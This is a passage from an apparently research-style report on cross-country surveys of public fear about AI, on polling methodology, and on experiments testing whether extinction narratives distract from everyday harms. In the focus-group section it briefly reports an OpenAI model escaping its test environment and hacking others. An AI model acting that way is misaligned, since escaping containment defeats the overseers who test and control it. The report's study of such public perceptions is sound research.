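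Inequality between countries is a similar case. HSRC's *Bridging innovation and inequality* argues that those who control AI gather wealth and influence, which could widen the gap between the Global North and South as well as between rich and poor within a country. Chileans' answers about who benefits give some public support to the claim about inequality within a country, but nobody asked them about the gap between North and South.

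Scholars of the Middle East raise a harm that hardly any pollster has asked the public about. Jones, Lynch and Telhami describe a student who asks an AI assistant for the capital of Israel and is told "Jerusalem", with no mention that most countries dispute this. The assistant presents one side of a dispute as settled fact, which is a different problem from false information, though a pollster might group the two together. It could matter a great deal to people whose side the assistant leaves out. Jones and colleagues surveyed academics, though, so their results can't show how many people in the region have noticed the problem.

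On dependence, exclusion and language, there are many more expert arguments that a harm is serious than findings that people fear it, and these are different kinds of evidence. Experts may well be right about harms the public hasn't noticed, and people who have never heard of AI can hardly be expected to list its dangers.

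## Why rankings differ between countries

Rankings differ between countries partly because people fear different things and partly because pollsters measure opinion in different ways. In September 2026, for example, Pew and Gallup each published results from 37 countries, but Pew stressed pessimism about AI and Gallup stressed optimism.

### Pew and Gallup compared

Pew's general question allows only one answer, while Gallup asks about each emotion separately. The table shows other differences between the surveys. Its details of Pew's survey come from The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026), and those of Gallup's come from Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026).

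| | Pew | Gallup |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the headline | Jobs | Emotions |
| Who answered | All adults | Adults who had heard of AI |
| Countries left out | China, among others | India, Australia, Malaysia, Germany and France, among others |
| Interviews | February to June 2026 | April to July 2026 |
| Sample | More than 50,000 people in all | About 1,000 per country |

The answer options probably explain most of the gap. Antipov (2026) reports in *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом* that a median of 72% of people who had heard of AI felt at least one positive emotion about it, while 41% felt at least one negative one. Curiosity was the most common feeling. If Gallup counts it as positive, as seems likely, the results will look positive even where people are curious about something they dread.

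Canadian results show how much a survey's format can affect its findings. In Pew's survey, 50% of Canadians were mainly concerned about AI, according to the Russian news agency АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026). In Gallup's, 64% of Canadians who had heard of AI were worried, yet positive feelings were more common than negative ones. More than 64% of this group must therefore have had positive feelings, and at least 28% must have had both (64 + 64 − 100).

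Canada, Britain and the Netherlands were in both surveys, and all three were negative in Pew's and positive in Gallup's. The choice of countries can't explain that difference, but it could have affected the medians. Gallup's list had seven rich Western countries and Pew's had at least nine, or 12 if Greece, Hungary and Poland count. Replacing five worried countries with five relaxed ones would move the median by five places. In Pew's 2025 survey, the shares of mainly concerned people covered a range of 34 points. If 37 countries were spread evenly over that range, five places would equal about 5 points. The countries missing from Gallup's list also partly offset each other, since Australians are among the most concerned publics and Indians were among the least in 2025.

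Gallup put its questions on emotions only to people who had heard of AI, which matters most in poor countries. In Malawi only 12% had heard of AI tools, so about 120 of some 1,000 respondents would have answered those questions, and the margin of error would be about 9 points. The median awareness across countries was 81%. In a country with median figures for awareness and both kinds of emotion, about 58% of all adults would report a positive feeling and 33% a negative one. Leaving out people who hadn't heard of AI raises both shares but doesn't change which is larger.

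Timing and interviewing probably explain little of the difference. The two fieldwork periods overlapped by about three months, and Pew Research Center says Gallup was one of the three organisations that directed its interviews.

The gap also narrows when Gallup asks about consequences instead of emotions. Chalfant reports that most people who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives in 25 of the 37 countries, but most expected it to be good for their country in only 18. Pew's question about jobs was also about the country, so the figure of 18 is the closer comparison.

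### How question format reorders worries

Pollsters can also change the order of people's worries without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 people fall into three groups, and everyone in a group gives the same ratings from 1 (no worry) to 10 (extreme worry):

| Harm | 40 people | 30 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Fraud | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Privacy loss | 6 | 7 | 6 |
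| Job loss | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| False information | 4 | 6 | 9 |

A pollster could average these ratings, ask for each person's three greatest worries, or ask for only the greatest. The results would be:

| Harm | Average rating | Among the top three | Single greatest worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 7.6 | 100% | 0% |
| Job loss | 6.8 | 60% | 30% |
| Privacy loss | 6.3 | 70% | 0% |
| False information | 6.1 | 30% | 30% |
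| Loss of control | 5.5 | 40% | 40% |

Loss of control ranks last by average rating, fourth when people choose three harms, and first when they choose only one. Fraud drops from first to joint last because everyone worries about it a good deal but nobody fears it most. The Beijing students' answers about existential risk also varied with the question format, but less.

Loss of control could rank lower again if the survey question were open-ended, just as fewer Britons named AI as a cause of extinction when they had no list to choose from. Some of the 40 people who fear loss of control most might write "scams" if a neighbour had just lost money to a scammer using a cloned voice.

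Survey results can depend heavily on how many answers each person may give. In YouGov's *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets*, 22% felt cautious about AI, 17% concerned and 16% optimistic, which suggests that each person chose one word. Gillespie and colleagues let people report several emotions and found 68% optimistic and 61% worried across 47 countries. The surveys covered different places, but that is very unlikely to explain a fourfold difference in optimism.

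How surveys treat "don't know" answers also affects the results. Pew Research Center (2026) warns that some of its Indian data from 2023 can't be compared directly with its 2026 data, because the share of people who gave no answer changed so much. Suppose half of those with a view are concerned. If 30% of respondents have no view, the published level of concern is 35%. If interviewers encourage people to answer and only 10% decline, it rises to 45%, though half of those with a view are still concerned.

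### Response style and its correction

Response style is hard to detect because it can look like strong opinion. In its survey, Ipsos (2026) found that people under 35 were the most likely to be nervous about AI (52%) and the most likely to be excited about it (56%). These two percentages don't show whether young people have stronger feelings in both directions or simply agree with more statements.

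The usual correction subtracts each person's average rating from each of their answers. Suppose everyone in country A rates their worry about job loss at 9 out of 10 and about loss of control at 8, while everyone in country B rates them at 6 and 7.

| | Job loss | Loss of control | Average | Job loss, corrected | Loss of control, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 9 | 8 | 8.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
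| Country B | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

People in country A worry more about both harms than people in country B, but only those in B rank loss of control first. After the correction, people in B appear to worry more about loss of control than people in A do.

Subtracting each person's average rating from their scores is right if people in country A give high numbers out of habit. But if they are more frightened, the correction removes a real difference. Someone who rates every harm at 10 and someone who rates every harm at 2 both end up with zeros throughout. Each person's corrected scores also add up to zero, so one harm can rise only if another falls. If a new scam made people in A rate fraud higher, their corrected score for loss of control would fall even though they feared it as much as before.

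The correction takes the same amount off all of a person's answers, so it doesn't change the order of harms within a country. A researcher who only wants to know what each country ranks first doesn't need it. It is useful for comparing how far apart the harms are, or for studying which worries go together. Without it, people who give high numbers to everything would make all worries seem related.

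A better approach is to estimate the habit of giving high ratings from questions unrelated to AI. If people in country A also rate crime, floods and food prices at about 8.5, their high ratings for AI are probably a habit, or a sign of general anxiety. If they rate those other problems at 5, AI does seem to worry them more. This requires a longer questionnaire, and the other problems have to be about equally serious in both countries.

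Subtracting each person's average also doesn't correct for a tendency to choose the ends of the scale. Two people with the same opinions could rate a pair of harms 10 and 2 or 7 and 5, and both would average 6. Researchers can divide each person's corrected scores by their spread, but this removes any real differences in how strongly people distinguish between harms.

### Samples, translation and caution

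Online surveys usually question the same number of people in each country, which can hide large differences in how much of each population they cover. Ipsos (2026), for instance, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of 21 countries for Google, including Singapore, Brazil and India. Nearly everyone in Singapore is online, and in Gallup's survey 79% of adults there had tried AI tools, compared with 3% in Malawi. An online panel in a country like Malawi would mostly represent a small and unusual minority.

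An urban online sample can understate a country's general concern about AI and also place jobs too high in its ranking of harms. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that people with less education and those who used the internet less often, whom such a sample can miss, were particularly likely to be mainly concerned about AI. Pew's 2026 results show that in many middle-income countries better educated people, whom the sample can overrepresent, are more likely to expect job losses.

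Translation creates smaller problems that are harder to notice. The French word "concerné" usually means affected by something, so a translator has to translate "concerned" with a word such as "inquiet", which is closer to "worried". As a standard check, a second translator turns the French back into English without seeing the original. This catches mistakes, but pollsters can't tell from it whether "inquiet" is slightly stronger, so that fewer people choose it. They could find out by randomly giving bilingual people one version or the other.

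Even with a perfect translation, people in different countries may think of different things when asked about AI. Lau and Nugroho found that an abstract definition of AI confused people, so Gallup's final questionnaire defines it by common uses and named tools, with examples that suit each country. These examples make the question easier to understand, but people who hear a chatbot named may think of different harms than people who hear an image generator named.

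In authoritarian states, people may also be careful about what they tell an interviewer. This can affect how harms rank as well as how much concern people report, because some fears are riskier to admit than others. Expressing worry about facial recognition by the police, unlike worry about phone scams, might be seen as criticising those in power. Surveillance could then rank below fraud in a survey even if people privately fear it more.

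A list experiment can estimate how many people worry about surveillance without asking anyone to admit it. A pollster shows half the respondents four worries and the other half the same four plus surveillance, and asks only how many of them apply. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of people worry about surveillance. But the estimate is imprecise. With 500 people in each group and answers that typically vary by about one item, the margin of error is about 12 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 18% to 42%.

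Caution probably isn't the only reason China appears so positive. Antipov reports that a majority strongly trusted the accuracy of AI's answers in only four of the countries Gallup surveyed: Israel, Vietnam, China and Nigeria. Of these, only Vietnam and China are one-party states, and saying that a chatbot makes mistakes carries little political risk.

### Use of AI

Not all the differences come from measurement. Gallup's results on AI use contain two opposite patterns. The first is that countries with more AI use seem to have more worry. An average of 29% of people in the seven rich Western countries use AI every day, compared with 17% in the other 30. The seven also have the highest levels of worry, from 57% in Malta to 74% in the United States.

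Within most countries it is the other way round. Antipov gives the share of people who were worried in the two North American countries:

| | Daily users | Less frequent users | Never used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 68% | 80% | 74% |
| Canada | 54% | 72% | 69% |

The link between AI use and worry in national averages does not show that using AI makes people anxious. Drawing that conclusion would be an ecological fallacy, which means inferring how individuals behave from a pattern among groups. Rich Western countries have many AI users, but they also differ from other countries in their news, politics and labour markets. If one of those differences makes users and non-users alike more anxious, these countries will have both heavy use and high worry, even if using AI calms people down.

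Differences in how often people use AI can't explain why Americans worry more than nearly everyone else. If every American used AI daily and worried as much as today's daily users do, 68% would be worried, about the same as in the Netherlands, which came second with 67%.

The figures do not show that using AI reduces worry. Gault quotes Diego-Rosell calling causality "the biggest unanswered question", since people who already trust AI may be more willing to use it. Worry also did not fall steadily with use. In both countries, people who had never used AI were slightly less worried than occasional users, perhaps because some of them rarely think about it.

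National differences are also older than ChatGPT, as the World Risk Poll showed. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) reports a survey of 10,005 people in eight countries, in which the four feelings in the title were more common in some countries than in others. Experience with chatbots can't have created these differences, though it may have changed them.

### Income and office work

People in richer countries are more likely to expect job losses and less likely to trust AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that 39% of people in advanced economies trusted AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging ones. Both patterns are correlations between countries.

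GZERO Media (2026) links the pessimism of advanced economies in Public First's poll to fears for white-collar and entry-level jobs, and the optimism of other countries to economic hopes. This is plausible because chatbots are better suited to office tasks than to manual work, and richer countries have more office workers. People may also be more confident of finding new work after losing a job when their economy is growing fast than when it is stagnant.

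Several countries don't fit the pattern that people in richer countries tend to be more concerned about AI. АПН reports that 52% of people in Brazil are mainly concerned, the same share as in the United States, though Brazil is much poorer. Israel and Singapore are rich, yet Israelis are unusually excited about AI and Begeek describes Singapore as much more optimistic than the United States. South Koreans have little general concern about AI but are pessimistic about its effects on jobs and inequality. In Pew's survey, 54% of them expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, the highest share of any country surveyed.

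The South Korean case suggests that income and office work may explain fear of job losses better than they explain feelings about AI as a whole. Evidence about individuals supports this. In many middle-income countries, better-educated people, who are more likely to work in offices, are also more likely to expect job losses. But general concern about AI is higher among less-educated people, which is the opposite of what the office-work explanation predicts. Office work may therefore help explain why job losses rank higher in some countries than in others, but it does not explain differences in how loss of control ranks.

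The idea that people who expect economic growth are calmer about AI is harder to test with these surveys. A good test would ask the same people about AI and their country's economic prospects, then compare their answers within each country. Economic hopes may also have limits. Pew found that the share of people expecting AI to narrow the gap between rich and poor was highest in Pakistan, at only 24%.

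### Trust in government

People may worry less about a dangerous technology if they think someone competent is in charge of it. Ipsos has found that nervousness about AI tends to be higher in countries where fewer people trust their government to regulate it. This, too, is a correlation between countries, but Pew Research Center's 2025 survey found a related pattern among individuals. People who were more enthusiastic about AI were also more likely to trust their own country to regulate it.

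A habit of agreeing with statements can't easily produce the Ipsos pattern, because it would make trust and nervousness rise together. Caution about criticising the state is a more serious problem because, in an authoritarian country, it could both raise the share of people who say they trust the government and lower the share who admit to being nervous. Researchers could test for this by checking whether the correlation remains among democracies alone.

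Even if the link between trust in government and worry about AI is real, it could run in either direction. People who trust the government may worry less about AI, or people who like AI may trust the government more because they see little for it to get wrong. Trust could also affect some worries more than others. Someone who trusts their government might worry less about police surveillance but just as much about an American company losing control of an AI system, since their own government couldn't prevent that.

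### News and national mood

How much people hear about AI explains little of the difference in concern between rich countries. АПН reports that more than half of people in Japan, Germany, France, Singapore and several other countries had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 48% in the United States and 47% in Canada, but Americans and Canadians were among the most concerned.

What people hear about AI could matter more than how much they hear. Gault points out that AI company insiders and enthusiasts have repeatedly told Americans that the technology could end all life. These warnings became especially prominent in September 2026, but Gallup finished its interviews in July, so only earlier warnings could have affected its results. Comparing countries by the amount of AI news doesn't capture differences in content, because reports on a new cancer drug and on an AI system escaping from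 its test environment both count as hearing about AI.

Some of the worry may have little to do with AI. Diego-Rosell suggested to Gault that people already under stress may carry it into their answers, which might help explain the results in Egypt and the Palestinian territories. He also said Gallup's data couldn't separate this stress from feelings about AI itself. Comparing worry about AI with worry about other things would help, as it does with response style. But if war has made people anxious and they also fear military AI, subtracting their general anxiety would remove part of the fear the researcher wanted to measure.

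### Beliefs about what AI can be

Comparing two countries can't test whether culture explains the differences that income and trust don't, though culture is a common explanation for them. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compares Germany and China, which the researchers chose because they had convenient access to participants in both. Any difference between the two groups could come from culture, income, politics, news or who took part. To show that culture matters, researchers need to name a specific belief, measure it in many countries and check whether it predicts what people fear.

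*Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (2024) surveyed 500 people in each country about AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Dong and colleagues asked which psychological traits, such as fairness or warmth, each occupation requires, and how far AI could have those traits. They preregistered the prediction that people fear AI in an occupation when it seems to lack the traits that the occupation requires.

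Suppose people in two countries both rate AI's potential for warmth at 4 out of 10. In the first country they think a care worker needs a 9, and in the second only a 6. The mismatch is 5 points in the first country and 2 in the second, so people in the first should be more afraid of AI care workers, even though both rate AI the same. Fear could also differ between two countries that agree on what a care worker needs but disagree about whether a machine could ever be warm.

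The results supported the prediction. Individuals with a larger mismatch tended to be more afraid, and differences between countries in the two kinds of belief helped predict the occupations in which each country's public feared AI. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between national averages, because the same explanation worked for individuals and for countries. But it is still a correlation, and someone who already dislikes the idea of an AI judge may then conclude that a machine can't be fair.

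The study by Dong and colleagues also explains differences in rank, which income and trust mostly do not. Whatever their overall level of concern, people in a country can fear AI judges more than AI doctors because they think judges need something that AI lacks. The study didn't ask about extinction or loss of control, but similar beliefs could affect how people rank those risks. People who think AI could form its own aims have much more reason to fear losing control of it than people who think of it as a tool that only follows instructions.

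## Experiments on whether talk of catastrophe changes other worries

What people read about AI may change which harms they fear. Two groups who want stricter rules think warnings of human extinction can backfire. Some critics of AI companies say the warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes. Some campaigners who fear a catastrophe themselves say the warnings are a poor way to win support, and that people respond better to everyday harms. Polls alone can't settle either claim, but experiments can help. If researchers randomly assign what participants read, a clear difference afterwards between participants who read different things probably comes from the reading.

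### The claim that extinction talk is a distraction

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender say in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that the real threats from AI include wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography, and they accuse AI companies of steering regulators towards imaginary dangers. Nature's June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, adds that the image of an all-powerful AI encourages investment and lets company executives dominate the debate. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that people may even come to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* takes a milder position, saying that policymakers need to understand the existential threat but should spend most of their time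 on more urgent risks.

These arguments mix a claim about individuals with a claim about institutions. People who read about human extinction from AI might worry less about biased software. A parliament might also spend time on extinction that it would otherwise have spent on biased software, even if no voter's worries had changed.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, mainly examine institutions. They divide the argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms into two steps. The first is that such talk increases investment in AI, gives technology executives more influence, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future. The second is that these effects cause the distraction. They find little support for either step. The release of ChatGPT explains the investment boom more simply, and California's governor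 signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They accept, though, that some trade-offs exist, since removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

One of these researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Their examples also stop in 2024, so they can't show what lawmakers have focused on since.

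### Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments

The claim about individuals is easier to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June. All participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology but were not probability samples.

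One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about everyday harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so the texts were similar in tone.

In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various harms. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how serious it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment included all three questions.

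The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. A dagger marks effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28† | – | +0.25† |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
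| AI's capability to cause everyday harm (1–5) | +0.18† | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause everyday harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of everyday harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of everyday harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made AI seem only modestly more capable of causing a catastrophe. An increase of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point on the five-point scale and the rest not moving. Six of the seven estimates for everyday harms are positive, the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts, though only one is clearly different from zero.

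The exception is in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of everyday harms 0.42 lower. This result narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests, though taken alone it would be strong evidence of distraction. The correction was needed because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

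The larger third experiment didn't reproduce this effect. Judging by the published statistics, the headlines lowered each of its three ratings of everyday harm by at most about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, if at all. But only the second experiment included Britons, so the third can't rule out an effect confined to Britain.

The order of the harms did not change either. In the third experiment, every group rated everyday harms as more likely than existential ones, including the people who had just read about extinction. The groups rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harms include the end of humanity. This may be because the scale stopped at 10 and many people gave both high scores.

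These questions measured what people believed about harms, although Hoes and Gilardi describe their results as being about concern. Someone can think job losses are likely without worrying about them. The experiments also tested the effect of five extra headlines on people who had probably seen many such warnings since 2023, so they can't show how years of coverage had already affected everyone, including the control group.

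A smaller American study used longer texts. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 people excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms, and questioned them before and after. Afterwards, readers had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers barely changed, and the results on loss of control were inconclusive. This fits with Hoes and Gilardi's results, but there was no control group for this comparison. The questions about work were also mostly about AI's abilities and people's preferences, so they don't measure worry about unemployment.

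### Seismic's test of campaign messages

The campaigners base their case on a different kind of study. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a local representative. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation and one for the campaign agency Blue State. They take extinction risk seriously, and their paper is about how to build public pressure for rules to reduce it.

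In a survey run through online panels on 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people in the United States compared 18 messages written for the study, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18).

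Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could lower a theme's score a good deal. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a single message about an AI therapist. Without it, people would have picked the theme as best and worst about equally often.

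Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, ahead of those about everyday concerns such as inequality and mental health, so the test does not show that people ignore all catastrophic harms. Trippenbach and colleagues think worries about global security may have helped these messages. Extinction may be unpersuasive because it is hard to picture, while most people know what a nuclear or chemical weapon does.

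Extinction messages may still have an effect even though they finished last. Each question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme has to finish last even if all six would make people sign a petition. To learn whether an extinction message works at all, researchers would have to compare how many people sign after reading it with how many sign after reading nothing. The Seismic test recorded which messages people chose but did not measure what they did afterwards.

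Jobs may also be a weaker campaign theme than the ranking implies. In focus groups, people cared deeply about work but rarely connected it to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which different groups of Americans read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given the 2026 date were not significantly more alarmed.

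Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why extinction ranks low: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI.

More recent focus groups suggest a simpler explanation, that many people had never heard of a real case. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on two rounds of American groups, in July and August 2026, whose members used a dial to react to messages as they heard them. In the first round, the researchers cited warnings from the heads of AI companies. These convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In the second, they described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others, known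 as the Hugging Face incident. Both liberals and conservatives then found catastrophic risks much more plausible.

Both scripts began with present problems such as jobs and privacy, so everyday harms introduced the catastrophic ones. But the researchers also changed other parts of the script between rounds, and a few focus groups can't show how common a reaction is among Americans.

### The Harvard event

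Hearing the argument in person can also raise people's estimates of the danger, at least among those who choose to attend. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for about 13 minutes.

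About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

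People who said they had known little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of those 15 raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. However, participants reported their prior knowledge only after the event, and an hour of discussion could have changed how much they thought they had known.

This audience differed greatly from the general public. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Afterwards, 96% agreed. The study had no control group, so nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same questions twice or wanting to agree with a speaker who was still in the room. Soares is also an author of the study.

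The survey had no questions about jobs, privacy or any other everyday harm, so it can't show whether people who finished it more worried about extinction were less worried about anything else.

### Concern, attention and willingness to act

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and Seismic's test can both be right because they measured different things. Suppose a woman rates the likelihood of mass job losses at 8 out of 10 and of extinction at 3. After reading headlines about extinction, she still rates job losses at 8 but raises extinction to 4. Hoes and Gilardi would find that she took extinction more seriously and job losses no less seriously. If Seismic then asked which message would make her sign a petition, she could still choose the one about jobs.

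Concern can grow for several harms at once, but attention is more limited. Psychologists have tested the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that people who become more worried about one threat become less worried about others. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural experiment. As attention to the virus grew, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. An earlier version of the research, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), found the same for terrorism.

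If AI harms work the same way, talk of extinction could push biased software off front pages and parliamentary agendas while people remained just as worried about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding and regulatory attention. But two harms from the same technology have more in common than a virus and climate change do, so one AI harm might also draw attention to another, as it did in the Engagious groups.

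More than a quarter of American voters think extinction from AI is likely, yet few of them treat AI as a top political issue. Making a danger feel closer also doesn't reliably change what people want done about it. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), researchers used AI to help people imagine living through the consequences of two distant policy problems: cuts to science funding and weak cybersecurity for satellites. Both problems came to feel closer, but compared with a placebo, the exercise clearly shifted policy attitudes only on satellites (by 0.67 standard deviations, versus 0.10 for science funding).

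### Why the results may not hold elsewhere

All of these experiments and message tests on AI took place in the United States, except for the British half of Hoes and Gilardi's second sample. There is no known replication in Asia, Africa or Latin America. Trippenbach and colleagues say their approach needs testing across the Global South, and their separate five-country survey covered only the United States and Europe.

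One reason for caution is that people have already read different news about AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that North American news about AI, unlike news elsewhere, stresses caution more strongly than innovation or collaboration. Another five alarming headlines may add little for an American who has already read dozens. They could have a much larger effect on someone who mostly reads about AI as a source of growth, whether on catastrophic worries, everyday ones or both.

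Low awareness of AI makes the effect even harder to predict. Hoes and Gilardi's participants already had firm enough views on everyday harms that a few headlines didn't displace them. Many South Africans have never heard of AI, so they have no worries about it for an extinction story to displace. The first story they hear about AI might instead determine which harms they think of later. The Harvard newcomers' large shifts are a reason to test this, but people who attend a book talk in Massachusetts are a poor guide to how people who have never used a chatbot would respond.

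The Seismic ranking may not hold in other countries either. Nigerians are about evenly split on whether AI will bring more jobs or fewer, so a message about layoffs might do worse there than in the United States. Nobody knows whether the top message would then be about children, weapons, or a harm that wasn't on the American list.

Repeating Hoes and Gilardi's experiment in Kenya would take more than translating the American materials. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither warnings of extinction nor the usual focus on immediate harms adequately describes what AI could do in the Global South, and gives the example of misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate chatbots. A Kenyan version would need headlines about harms that Kenyans recognise, and interviewers who could read them aloud in local languages to people without internet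 access. The interviewers should also ask people both to rate each harm and to choose between harms, then return some weeks later to see whether any change had lasted.

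## Which rules and regulators people want

Pollsters have to ask people directly which rules they want, because people who share a fear about AI can disagree about who should address it. Among people who fear losing their jobs to AI, one may want a law from her own parliament, another may want an international agreement, and a third may trust AI companies to deal with the problem themselves.

Fear of AI is only loosely linked to support for regulating it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries whether AI was more of a risk or an opportunity, and whether it requires regulation. The correlation between the two answers was 0.11, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI but agreed most strongly that it needs regulation, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale. Indian respondents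 agreed least, averaging 4.8. A general tendency to give high ratings may have raised the Chinese average, because Chinese respondents also rated every proposal in the survey higher than respondents elsewhere did.

Policy Magazine describes a similar pattern in an Ipsos survey. Support for government regulation was strongest in Africa and the Middle East, the regions most positive about AI's benefits. South Africans don't fit that pattern in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey. Their support for regulation was the second lowest of the seven countries, though still clearly above the midpoint.

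### How the seven-country experiment worked

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, which is the best international evidence so far on what kind of AI rules people prefer. In December 2025, the survey company Dynata used online panels to question just over 2,000 adults in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI: three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. A short text introduced each field and described both benefits and risks. The text on the workplace, for example, mentioned productivity and economic growth as well as lost jobs. The proposals varied in three ways:

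| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Aim | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms, or strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Mode | Government authorities develop the rules, or technology firms do |
| Level | The rules apply nationally, or internationally |

A computer picked the options at random. For each pair, people chose the proposal they preferred, then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Each person judged nine pairs, making 256,302 proposals in all. Lundgren and Tallberg's main predictions, registered in advance, were that people would favour safety, government and international rules.

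### How to calculate the effect of a feature

The average effect of a feature is the change in a proposal's chance of being chosen when that feature changes, averaged over all combinations of the other features. (Researchers call it the average marginal component effect.) Suppose that proposals vary only in aim and level, and that people choose each type this often:

| | National | International | Average |
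|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 54% | 58% | 56% |
| Innovation | 42% | 46% | 44% |
| Average | 48% | 52% | 50% |

People choose safety proposals 56% of the time and innovation proposals 44% of the time, so the effect of safety is 12 percentage points. The effect of international rules is 4 points (52 − 48). The computer assigns the features at random, so safety proposals are no more likely than innovation proposals to be international, and a preference for international rules can't explain the 12-point effect.

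These effects look smaller than the preferences behind them because the aim couldn't influence anyone's choice when both proposals in a pair had the same one, such as safety. The real experiment had eight possible proposals and never paired one with itself, so each proposal faced one of seven others, three with the same aim and four with the other.

The effect of safety across the seven countries was 12.5 points, all of it from the four-sevenths of pairs in which the aims differed. In those pairs the gap was about 22 points (12.5 × 7/4), with about 61% of choices going to safety and 39% to innovation.

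The same calculation for the other two features gives about 53% for government over technology firms and 53% for international over national rules. People do lean both ways on average, but only slightly. The position of a proposal on the screen mattered more, since people chose the first one in a pair 56% of the time. (This doesn't bias the results, because every feature appeared equally often in first place.)

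An average effect also can't show how many people hold a preference. An effect of zero could mean that nobody cares about a feature, or that half the population strongly wants one option and half strongly wants the other.

### Results by country

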